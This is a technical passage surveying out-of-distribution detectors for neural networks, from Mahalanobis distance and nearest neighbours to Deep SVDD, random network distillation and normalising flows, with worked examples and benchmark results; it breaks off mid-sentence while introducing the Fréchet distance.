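Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the best-known detector of this kind. It models the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. Fitting it means computing two things:

- The class mean *μ*ⱼ is the average feature vector of the training images in class *j*.
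- The covariance matrix *S* describes how much the features vary around their class means and which of them vary together. It is the average of (*h* − *μ*)(*h* − *μ*)ᵀ over all training images, where *μ* is the mean of the image's own class.

All classes share the same covariance matrix, because a separate one for each class would take far more data. ImageNet has about 1,000 training images per class, while the second-last layer of a common ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50, has 2,048 features. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer images than features has no inverse, and the method needs the inverse to compute the squared Mahalanobis distance from a new feature vector *h* to each class:

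*d*ⱼ(*h*) = (*h* − *μ*ⱼ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*ⱼ)

The novelty score is the distance to the nearest class, minⱼ *d*ⱼ(*h*). It is also a density estimate in disguise, since the logarithm of a Gaussian's density is

log *p*(*h* | *j*) = −½ *d*ⱼ(*h*) − ½ log det(2π*S*)

The last term is the same for every input and every class, so ranking inputs by distance to the nearest class is the same as ranking them by their density under that class.

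As an example, take a class with its mean at zero and two uncorrelated features, whose variances are 4 and 0.25. The formula then divides each squared coordinate by the variance of that feature:

- The point (3, 0) has a squared distance of 3² / 4 = 2.25.
- The point (0, 1.5) has a squared distance of 1.5² / 0.25 = 9.

The point (0, 1.5) is half as far from the mean as (3, 0) in ordinary distance. But it lies three standard deviations out, in a direction where the class hardly varies, while (3, 0) is only one and a half standard deviations out. Half the difference between the squared distances, measured in standard deviations, is 3.375, so the model's density is *e*³·³⁷⁵, or about 29, times higher at (3, 0). If the features are correlated, the formula does the same calculation along rotated axes that follow the shape of the cloud.

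There is a theoretical reason for using Gaussians. If the features of every class followed a Gaussian with the same covariance, the probability of each class given *h* would be exactly a softmax. The term *h*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*h* is the same in every class's distance, so it cancels and leaves logits that are linear in *h*. Other distributions can also lead to a softmax, so Gaussian clouds are plausible, but this doesn't show that training produces them. Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each test image to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the network's own softmax. This is evidence that the Gaussian model fits reasonably well near the class centres, but a novelty detector has to work far from them.

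Lee and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD inputs. The AUROC was 0.90 for softmax confidence and 0.94 for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis AUROC rose to 0.99 when they also changed each image's pixels slightly to move it towards the nearest class and used a weighted sum of distances from several layers.

The additions need tuning, which Lee and colleagues did on 1,000 familiar and 1,000 OOD images from the same sources as the test images. They also tried replacing the OOD images with familiar images altered to fool the network. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, this lowered the AUROC on three OOD datasets from about 0.98 to between 0.82 and 0.88, which was still better than softmax confidence, at 0.76 to 0.80. The lower scores are a more realistic estimate for a system whose designers don't know what unfamiliar inputs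 to expect.

### Nearest neighbours

Real feature clouds need not be Gaussian. When Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a standard normality test on the features of each class, the features failed it. Their own detector assumes no shape at all:

1. Divide each training image's feature vector by its length, so that all vectors have length one, and store the results.
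2. Do the same to the new input's features.
3. Find the distance *r* from the new vector to its *k*-th nearest stored vector, and use it as the novelty score.

This is also a density estimate. If *k* of the *n* stored vectors lie within distance *r*, the density nearby is roughly

*p* ≈ *k* / (*n* · *c* · *r*ᵐ⁻¹)

where *m* is the number of features and *c* is a constant. The exponent is *m* − 1 because vectors of length one lie on the surface of a sphere. With 512 features, doubling *r* would divide the estimate by 2⁵¹¹, so the density is not much use as a number. The ranking is still usable, because it depends only on *r*.

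Without dividing each feature vector by its length, the detector accepted nearly all OOD images in an ImageNet test. In Sun and colleagues' network, familiar images had longer feature vectors than OOD images, so the familiar images also tended to lie further from each other.

On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score averaged an AUROC of 0.95 across five OOD datasets, compared with 0.87 for the Mahalanobis distance on the same network. The Mahalanobis distance did slightly better on house numbers (0.98 against 0.95) but much worse on photographs of places (0.70 against 0.90). The gap was wider on ImageNet, where the nearest-neighbour score reached 0.84 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.55. Sun and colleagues suggest that Gaussian distributions fit the features less well when there are more classes and the images are more complex.

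The size of that gap doesn't seem to be general, though. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, also tested both methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with somewhat different OOD images. They measured 0.90 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.86 for nearest neighbours.

The two methods also differ in their need for labels and storage. The Gaussian method uses class labels, and for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet it stores about 6 million numbers, most of them in the covariance matrix. Inverting this matrix can be numerically unstable, but it happens only once per network, and *TrustMix* (2026) describes the computation as negligible compared with training. The nearest-neighbour method needs no labels, but storing the features of every ImageNet training image takes more than 2 billion numbers. Sun and colleagues found that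 a random 1% of the images worked just as well, provided that *k* was reduced in proportion, from 1,000 to 10.

Studies disagree about whether nearest neighbours or Gaussian methods such as the Mahalanobis distance are faster. Sun and colleagues measured 7 milliseconds per image for softmax confidence, 10 for nearest neighbours with all the training images, and 36 for the Mahalanobis distance. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the opposite order, with nearest neighbours taking 258 seconds and a Gaussian method 75 on the same set of images. The difference probably comes from the implementations. Krumpl and colleagues optimized a more elaborate Gaussian detector until, for batches of at least 16 images, it added less than 1% to the network's running time.

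### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Far OOD inputs differ from the training data in both content and style, while near OOD inputs resemble it. For a CIFAR-10 network, images of house numbers are far OOD, and photographs from CIFAR-100 are near OOD because they show new classes in the same style. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), Ren, Fort and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance works well for far OOD inputs but often fails for near ones. They attribute this to the many feature directions that add to the distance without helping to separate OOD inputs from the training data.

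Their fix is to fit one more Gaussian, with its own mean and covariance, to all the training features regardless of class. If *d*₀(*h*) is the squared distance to this background Gaussian, the relative Mahalanobis distance is

minⱼ *d*ⱼ(*h*) − *d*₀(*h*)

Up to constants, this is a likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the features are under the nearest class with how probable they are under the training data as a whole.

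Suppose the earlier example had two more classes of the same size and shape, centred at (0, 6) and (0, −6). The background Gaussian then has a variance of 4 in the first feature, as before, but 24.25 in the second, because the classes are spread out along it. The background distance is 2.25 for the point (3, 0) and only 0.09 for (0, 1.5), so their relative distances are 0 and 8.91. The first feature has no effect on the score because the classes don't differ in it.

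Ren and colleagues compared the scores on three near-OOD tests with networks trained from scratch. The AUROCs were:

| Familiar and OOD data | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| DNA sequences | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

The relative distance clearly improves on the plain one, but its AUROC is only 0.004 to 0.025 higher than that of softmax confidence. Its advantage over the plain distance mostly disappeared for large pretrained networks after further training on the familiar data. For one such network, a vision transformer, the plain distance reached an AUROC of 0.94 on the first test and the relative distance reached 0.93.

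The DNA test also showed that a detector can get worse as the classifier improves. As training continued, the network's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%, while the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.66 to 0.53. The relative distance improved along with the accuracy and then levelled off.

### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

The Mahalanobis distance works very well for some networks and badly for others that are just as accurate. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced much of this variation to the length of the feature vectors. They measured detectors by FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so a lower value is better.

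If the feature vectors came from the fitted Gaussians, their lengths would hardly vary within a class, because random deviations in a thousand or so features largely average out. In SwinV2-B, an accurate ImageNet classifier, the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. Longer vectors had larger Mahalanobis distances whether the image was familiar or not, so the detector classified OOD images with short vectors as familiar. Müller and Hein confirmed the effect by rescaling the vectors of OOD images, which became easier to detect when the vectors were lengthened and harder when they were shortened.

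In the first example, halving the point (0, 1.5) to (0, 0.75) keeps its direction but reduces its squared distance from 9 to 2.25. Plain black images are an extreme case of this problem. They contain so little variation that they tend to produce weak activations, and therefore short vectors, although they look nothing like the training data.

Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances, so only the vector's direction affects the score. Normalizing also makes the shared covariance matrix fit the individual classes better. For SwinV2-B, a measure of how far the variances of individual classes deviate from the shared ones fell from 0.26 to 0.12.

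Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five OOD datasets. The average FPR95 was:

| Detector | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |

Normalizing improved the plain Mahalanobis distance for 41 of the 44 networks. For SwinV2-B, the FPR95 fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. The largest change was in a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. Its FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%, while a ResNet-50 with ordinary training got slightly worse, from 49.5% to 52.0%. The other two networks that did not improve were vision transformers trained with augreg, a recipe of carefully chosen data augmentation and regularization. Their feature lengths already behaved roughly as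 the Gaussian model predicts, so normalizing had little to correct.

The gains were clearest on inputs that should be easy to reject. Müller and Hein tested detectors on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, and counted a detector as failing on a kind if it accepted more than 10% of those images. On three different networks, the plain distance failed on 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 kinds, while Mahalanobis++ failed on none. On CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis++ lowered the average FPR95 over eight networks from 52.5% to 44.1%.

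Normalizing discards any information in a feature vector's length. In Sun and colleagues' network, OOD images produced shorter vectors, so length alone could have helped to detect them. Müller and Hein show that this pattern does not hold for networks in general, so discarding the length is a sensible default.

### Extreme training features

Unusual vectors in the training data can also cause a detector to make errors. Liu and colleagues found that, within single features, most training values cluster around the mean but some lie far from it. These extreme values were on average further from the features of familiar test images than from those of near OOD images, so they distort the distances and make near OOD images seem relatively familiar.

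Liu and colleagues correct this by clipping the stored features before computing distances. For each feature, they calculate how far the training values lie from the mean and choose a limit that most of them stay within. If the limit is 2, for example, a value 7 above the mean becomes 2 above the mean. They don't clip the features of the test images.

Clipping lowered the FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour score by 5.7 percentage points on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs. NNGuide combines nearest-neighbour distance with the classifier's confidence, and clipping lowered its average FPR95 over five OOD datasets from 27.9% to 25.3% on ImageNet and from 9.6% to 8.7% on CIFAR-10. Clipping added three to six seconds to a test run of one to four minutes. The benefit depends on the limit, because clipping too many values removes useful information. The Gaussian detector gained less than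 the others, and Liu and colleagues think this may be because its assumptions don't match the clipped features.

### Results on near and far OOD inputs

Kim and Yoon (2026) report results on ImageNet in *MahaVar* and introduce a detector that builds on Mahalanobis++. They noticed that a familiar image usually lies close to one class mean and far from the others, while an OOD image's distances to the class means are more even. Their score is therefore the distance to the nearest class minus a multiple of the variance of the distances across classes. They used some OOD images to choose the multiple, so MahaVar does not rely on familiar data alone.

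They followed OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for such detectors, and averaged the AUROC over three networks. SSB-Hard and NINCO are the near OOD datasets, and the other three are far OOD:

| Detector | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
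| Mahalanobis | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| MahaVar | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The best distance scores detect far OOD images well, and clearly better than softmax confidence does, but they still struggle with near OOD images. On SSB-Hard, a near OOD dataset, the plain Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours did worse than softmax confidence. Even MahaVar accepted 76% of the SSB-Hard images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones, compared with 16% of the images in iNaturalist, a far OOD dataset. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) and *COMBOOD* (2026) also report weak near OOD results for Gaussian scores.

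Classifications of datasets as near or far OOD differ between papers. Liu and colleagues count iNaturalist as near OOD, so a method that "improves near-OOD detection" in one paper may have improved far-OOD detection by the standards of another. Müller and Hein also note that most of the OOD datasets in OpenOOD contain some images of ImageNet classes by mistake, which a detector is right to accept. The exception is NINCO, whose makers removed such images. On NINCO alone, normalizing lowered the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance by 10.9 points, compared with 7.6 points on all five datasets.

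Detectors can also miss large changes to the input. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, a 2026 paper, tested detectors on recordings of brain activity that had been distorted in several ways. The Mahalanobis distance beat the other detectors when the distortion changed the sampling rate, shuffled the channels or changed the reference electrode. It did worse than chance when the distortion was a filter that removes low frequencies, which means that the filtered recordings tended to score as closer to the training data than the originals did. This may be because removing part of the signal weakened the activations, as with the plain black images.

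### The choice of layer

Most of these results use the second-to-last layer. Its features mainly reflect differences between the classes, so they may contain little trace of changes such as different lighting or imaging equipment. Earlier layers respond to simpler properties like edges and textures, and Lee and colleagues found that the distance often worked better there. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that early layers look promising for detecting changes in the appearance of familiar classes, but that it is still hard to know in advance which layer to use.

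There may be no single layer that works best in every case. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) reports that, in tests on medical images with synthetic artefacts added, the best layer depended on the type of artefact. The paper recommends using separate detectors at several depths, which proved more robust than using a single one.

Another option is to learn each layer's weight, as Lee and colleagues did, but Krumpl and colleagues found that the weights depend on the OOD images used to learn them. Early layers received the most weight for some tissue slides, middle layers for surgical video and late layers for ImageNet. Even two near-OOD datasets for ImageNet led to different weights.

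Their own detector, PRISM, avoids the choice. It averages each layer's activations over the image, scales the resulting vectors to length one and joins them into a single long vector. It then keeps the 512 directions in which the training vectors vary most, and computes a Mahalanobis distance within them. Finally, it multiplies this distance by the squared length of whatever part of the vector lies outside those directions. All of this uses familiar data only. Krumpl and colleagues compared PRISM with other detectors on natural photographs, medical images and pictures from industrial inspection. The average AUROCs were:

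| Detector | Natural | Medical | Industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Mahalanobis with learned layer weights | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| PRISM | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

These averages are not directly comparable with Kim and Yoon's because they include some "extreme" OOD images, which are even less like the training data than far OOD ones. The learned weights gave the best medical results, but the same method scored only 0.54 on ImageNet, close to guessing. The method is reasonable for a hospital that has collected examples of the unfamiliar images it expects, but risky otherwise.

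The relative Mahalanobis distance helped on natural images but did much worse than the plain distance on medical ones, possibly because it ignores features in which the classes don't differ. In the example with three classes, the relative distance was zero at (3, 0) and would also be zero at (30, 0). A new scanner or surgical instrument could change the features that the relative distance ignores.

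## Learned support estimates and generative models of activations

The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances are density estimates, so detectors that use them flag an input when few training inputs resemble it, even though a network can handle rare kinds of input well. Some novelty detectors therefore estimate the support of the training data, which is the region that familiar activations occupy, regardless of how often they fall in each part of it. Others use a second neural network to model the density in far more detail than a Gaussian allows.

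### Support and density

Suppose the cat-dog classifier's training set has 100,000 photographs, and 100 of them show sphynx cats, a hairless breed. The classifier learns to label these correctly, and their activations form a small, separate cluster. On a single feature, ordinary cats and dogs might be spread evenly from 0 to 1, and sphynx cats evenly from 5 to 6. The density is then 0.999 in the first interval, 0.001 in the second and zero elsewhere. A density detector with a threshold of 0.01 would reject every sphynx cat. A support estimate would accept both intervals and reject only inputs outside them, such as one at 3.

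Formally, the support is the smallest closed set that contains a familiar activation with probability one. A density detector with threshold *t* accepts the set {*h* : *p*(*h*) ≥ *t*}, which approaches the support as *t* falls to zero. In practice, support and density detectors are hard to distinguish, because a finite sample does not determine exactly where the support ends. A nearest-neighbour detector can behave like either, depending on *k*. It accepts a new sphynx cat at *k* = 10, because the cat has ten close neighbours in its own cluster, but flags it at *k* = 1,000, because the thousandth neighbour is an ordinary cat or dog far away.

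Support also has a mathematical advantage over density, because a continuous, invertible change of coordinates preserves whether a point is in the support but can change which of two points has the higher density. Density rankings can change because the transformation can stretch some regions of feature space and squeeze others.

It is less clear that ignoring frequency helps to predict errors. Networks tend to do worse on kinds of input that were rare in training. The classifier trained on 100 dogs and a single cat could get a second, similar cat wrong, and a support estimate could still accept it. Density is safer for rare inputs that the network has learned badly, while support is better for those it has learned well. Neither kind of detector can distinguish these cases without a record of errors.

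### Deep SVDD

One-class classification learns a boundary around familiar data without any examples of what lies outside. A classic method, support vector data description (SVDD), finds the smallest sphere that encloses most of the data in a fixed feature space. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, train a neural network to produce the feature space as well. Their simpler version, One-Class Deep SVDD, has three steps:

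1. Run the network φ with its initial weights on some training data, and fix the centre *c* at the mean of its outputs.
2. Train the weights to minimize the average of ‖φ(*x*) − *c*‖² over the training data, plus a penalty on large weights.
3. Score a new input by its squared distance ‖φ(*x*) − *c*‖² from the centre.

The other version also learns a radius, and its setting ν limits the fraction of training inputs left outside the sphere. With ν = 0.01, the sphere could leave out all the sphynx cats, which are only 0.1% of the data, so Deep SVDD is not a pure support estimate. Ruff and colleagues note that the older SVDD, with a common choice of feature space, estimates the region where the density exceeds some level.

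The training objective also has a useless solution, in which the network maps every input to *c*. All the distances are then zero, and an airplane gets the same score as a cat. Ruff and colleagues prove that this "hypersphere collapse" can happen if training can move the centre, if the network has bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its outputs), or if its activation functions have an upper or lower limit other than zero. Their networks avoid all three, but *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) still describes preventing collapse as a recurring question for such methods.

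Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD by treating one class of a dataset as familiar and the other nine as novel, for each class in turn. On handwritten digits, its AUROC averaged 0.95, compared with 0.91 for the older SVDD. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, both methods averaged 0.65, as did a simple density estimate computed from compressed pixels, so learning the feature space brought no average gain there. When birds were the familiar class, Deep SVDD's AUROC was 0.51, close to guessing.

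A sphere can also be a poor outline of the data. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that Deep SVDD pulls training points towards the centre but does not spread them evenly around it. The sphere can then contain a large empty space, and an unfamiliar input that lands there will be mistaken for a familiar one.

### Orthonormal certificates

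In *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2018) train a set of functions, called certificates, on a frozen network's features. Each certificate should return zero for every training example. A new input that gets values far from zero is probably unfamiliar.

The idea comes from imagining two classifiers, one that separates cats and dogs from airplanes and one that separates them from house numbers. The classifiers would be different functions, but both would return zero for cats and dogs. The designers don't know which unfamiliar inputs will turn up, so they want many different functions that all return zero for cats and dogs.

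A function that is zero everywhere would also satisfy the requirement, so the training has to rule it out. If the columns of a matrix *C* are the certificates, training minimizes

average of ℓ(*C*ᵀ*h*, 0) + λ‖*C*ᵀ*C* − *I*‖

where ℓ is a loss function and *I* is the identity matrix. The second term pushes each certificate towards length one and makes the certificates perpendicular to each other. The novelty score is ‖*C*ᵀ*h*‖².

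With the squared error as the loss, the certificates point in the directions in which the training features vary least. In the earlier example of a class with variances of 4 and 0.25, a single certificate would depend only on the second feature. It would give (3, 0) a score of 0 and (0, 1.5) a score of 2.25. The Mahalanobis distance also gives more weight to the second feature, but it does not ignore the first. The certificate would give even (300, 0) a score of 0, although no training example is near it. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz prove a related result implying that certificates can detect OOD inputs only if these differ from the training data in the directions that the certificates measure.

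The number of certificates also matters. If there are as many certificates as features and *C* is perfectly orthonormal, the score is the squared length of *h*, and the training data does not affect it. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz describe a layer of this size, so their method seems to depend on *C* being only approximately orthonormal.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) comes from reinforcement learning, where it helps agents to seek out unfamiliar situations. It uses two networks with the same architecture. The target network *g* keeps its random initial weights. The predictor *u* starts from different random weights and learns to imitate the target on the training data. With *K* outputs, the novelty score is the average squared error:

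(1/*K*) Σᵢ (*u*ᵢ(*h*) − *g*ᵢ(*h*))²

The target's outputs have no meaning. They are useful because the predictor can only learn to imitate them where it has training data.

As a linear example, suppose there are two features and the second is zero throughout the training data. The target computes 2*h*₁ + 3*h*₂, and the predictor starts at *h*₁ − *h*₂. Training raises the predictor's first weight to 2 but never changes the second, because *h*₂ is always zero. The remaining error is −4*h*₂, so the score is its square, 16*h*₂². The input (5, 0) scores 0, and (0, 1) scores 16. Like the certificate, this linear version would miss an extreme value of the first feature. A nonlinear network can detect such values, because it can match the target on the training points without matching it further along the same line.

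In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that, in the limit of infinitely wide networks, half the score of an RND model with *K* outputs has the same distribution as the variance among the predictions of *K* + 1 separately trained networks. One predictor can therefore replace an ensemble, which takes much more compute. In a small experiment with 10 training points and 5,000 test points, the gap between the two quantities shrank as the networks got wider. But infinitely wide networks do not learn new features during training, and Zanger and colleagues leave open how far the result applies to networks that do.

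In this limit, the ensemble's variance depends on where the training inputs lie but not on their labels, so RND can match it without using labels. For the same reason, neither score can reveal regions where the labels are noisy or where all the networks make the same mistake.

The theory assumes that the predictor trains until it makes no errors on the training data. It then fits 100 sphynx cats as well as the other 99,900 animals, so RND behaves like a support estimate. Earlier in training, the predictor's error on an input also depends on how common similar inputs are in the training data. Suppose that in the linear example one training vector in 1,000 is (0, 1) and the rest are (1, 0). The error in the second weight then shrinks about 1,000 times more slowly than the error in the first. Stopping training early therefore makes the score partly a density estimate.

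### A comparison on last-layer features

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz compared these methods on features from the last layer of image classifiers. They split each dataset's ten classes into five familiar and five novel ones, trained the classifiers on the familiar classes only and measured how well each score detected the novel ones. The AUROCs were:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Handwritten digits | House numbers |
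|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Distance to nearest training points | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| RND | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Orthonormal certificates | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Classifier trained on the novel classes | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The certificates did best on average, but Deep SVDD and RND did much worse than softmax confidence. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz attribute Deep SVDD's results to the variety of the familiar data, since it has to fit all five classes into a single sphere. These are near OOD tests, on which distance scores also tend to do poorly. RND might do better on inputs that differ more from the training data.

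It is not clear why the certificates worked so well. If they only found the directions of least variance, principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find them, should have done about as well. But the PCA detector in the same experiment reached only 0.55 to 0.64, although it may have used different directions. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz also recommend training certificates with the original task's loss function instead of squared error, so the certificates that did well may differ from those the theory describes.

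### Extrapolation and the convex hull

The convex hull is a more direct way to define where the training data ends. It is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. By a common definition, a network interpolates when a new point lies inside the hull and extrapolates when it lies outside. A computer can check whether a point is inside by testing whether any such weighted average equals it.

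It might seem natural to raise an alarm whenever an input falls outside the hull. However, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that nearly every new input does so once there are more than about 100 dimensions. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a *d*-dimensional ball. As *d* grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds about

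2^(*d*/2) / *d*

This comes to about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and more than 10⁷⁴ for 512. The numbers are this large because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains. Similarly, each point on a circle lies outside the hull of the others, however many there are.

The problem remains even though images occupy only a small part of pixel space. When Balestriero and colleagues generated data along a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions, the number of points needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve passed through.

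They also tested the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. From its 512 features they picked 10, 20 or 30 at random, and measured the share of test images inside the hull of the training images:

| Features used | Handwritten digits | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

A point inside the hull in all 512 dimensions is also inside it in any 30 of them, so the share of points inside the hull cannot be higher in the full feature space. With 30 features, a detector that flags points outside the hull would flag 99% of the ImageNet test images, which are all familiar. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether a point is inside the hull is a poor indicator of how well a network will perform. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls computing the hull "ultimately useless" when there are more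 dimensions than training points.

Unfamiliar inputs can also fall inside the hull. The point halfway between a cat's features and a dog's is always inside it, even if no real photograph produces similar features. A point's distance from the hull might be more informative than whether it is inside. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that image classifiers need to extrapolate even with 64 features, but describes the extrapolation as limited.

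Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often move towards a constant. This constant is the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs, it is 50% for each. They also found that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce smaller activations, so the network's bias terms have more influence on the output.

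Hein and colleagues proved that confidence rises instead, but for inputs scaled up without limit, whose activations grow. Unusual photographs often make the activations shrink. The drift towards a constant is only a tendency, so some unfamiliar inputs will still get confident answers. Where the drift occurs, it helps softmax confidence detect unfamiliar inputs, but the smaller activations could hide those inputs from detectors that are sensitive to feature length, such as certificates.

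### Normalising flows and the likelihood paradox

A normalising flow is a neural network that estimates density without assuming a simple shape. It learns an invertible function *f* that turns familiar activations into standard Gaussian noise, *z* = *f*(*h*). The density of *h* then follows from that of *z*:

log *p*(*h*) = log *N*(*f*(*h*)) + log |det *J*(*h*)|

Here *N* is the standard Gaussian density and *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *f*. The second term corrects for stretching by *f*. For a single Gaussian feature with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the flow would multiply every value by 10, so the density of *h* would be ten times that of *z*.

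Even an accurate density model can fail to detect novel inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) found that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The flow modeled pixels, but the same problem can arise with hidden activations.

One explanation is that the house numbers vary less and lie closer to the middle of the distribution. Suppose familiar activations have 512 independent features, each a standard Gaussian, and unfamiliar activations have the same mean but a variance of only 0.25 per feature. Under a model that fits the familiar data exactly, the log density is −½‖*z*‖² plus a constant. The average of ‖*z*‖² is 512 for familiar inputs and 128 for unfamiliar ones, so the model ranks them in the wrong order, giving the unfamiliar inputs a log density that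 is higher by 192 on average.

This is possible because a point can have high density without being typical. The density is highest at zero, but familiar inputs almost never land near it. Their squared length has a standard deviation of 32, so nearly all have squared lengths between about 400 and 620. A second paper by Nalisnick and colleagues, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed flagging likelihoods that are either unusually low or unusually high. In the example, a squared length of 128 is 12 standard deviations below the average, so a typicality test would easily detect it.

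But a typicality test still reduces each input to one number. A vector whose first feature is 22.6 and whose other 511 features are zero has a squared length of about 512, so it passes the test even though that first feature is extremely large. Averaging over a group of inputs makes the test more sensitive, but many detectors have to evaluate inputs one at a time.

### The logpZO score

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, introduced a flow-based score called logpZO for robot policies. Its input combines image features from the policy's encoder with the state of the robot, and contains 274 numbers in one of the simulated tasks. The flow learns by flow matching, which works as follows:

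1. Take a familiar vector *h*, draw Gaussian noise *z* and a random number *s* between 0 and 1, and compute the point *h* + *s*(*z* − *h*) on the line between them.
2. Train a network *v* to predict the direction *z* − *h* from this point and *s*.
3. For a new input *h*, estimate the matching noise as *ẑ* = *h* + *v*(*h*, 0).
4. Use ‖*ẑ*‖² as the novelty score.

The score omits the stretching term, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Xu and colleagues expect *ẑ* to look like Gaussian noise when the input is familiar, so a large ‖*ẑ*‖² would suggest that the input is unfamiliar.

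The one-step estimate should behave differently. At *s* = 0 the network receives *h* itself, which contains no information about the noise if the two are independent. The best prediction of *z* − *h* is then its average, −*h*, so *ẑ* is zero. The score would be near zero for familiar inputs and larger wherever the network has not learned to return −*h*. The score is therefore similar to RND, but with a simple target in place of a random network. It would be closer to a support estimate than a density estimate, although a network might extrapolate such a simple target far beyond its training data.

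Xu and colleagues also describe a version that follows the flow from *s* = 0 to *s* = 1 in many steps. A well-trained flow would turn familiar inputs into Gaussian noise. The typicality problem would return, however, because an unfamiliar input that ends up near zero would get a low score. In their robot experiments, logpZO and RND performed best overall.

### The Generative Latent Prior

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained much larger models of this kind on the activations of language models. Their model, the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), is trained on activations from the residual stream, the vector that a language model keeps for each token (a word or part of a word) and updates at each layer.

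GLP's training data consists of one billion activations from a middle layer of two Llama models, with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, run on web text. Each activation has 2,048 numbers in the smaller model and 4,096 in the larger one. GLP learns by flow matching, as logpZO does, on activations rescaled so that every feature has a mean of zero and a variance of one. It treats each token's activation separately. To generate a new activation, it starts from noise and follows the predicted direction back towards the data in many small steps.

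Nobody can judge a generated activation by looking at it, so Luo and colleagues used the Fréchet distance. It compares the means μ and covariance matrices *S* of two sets of activations:

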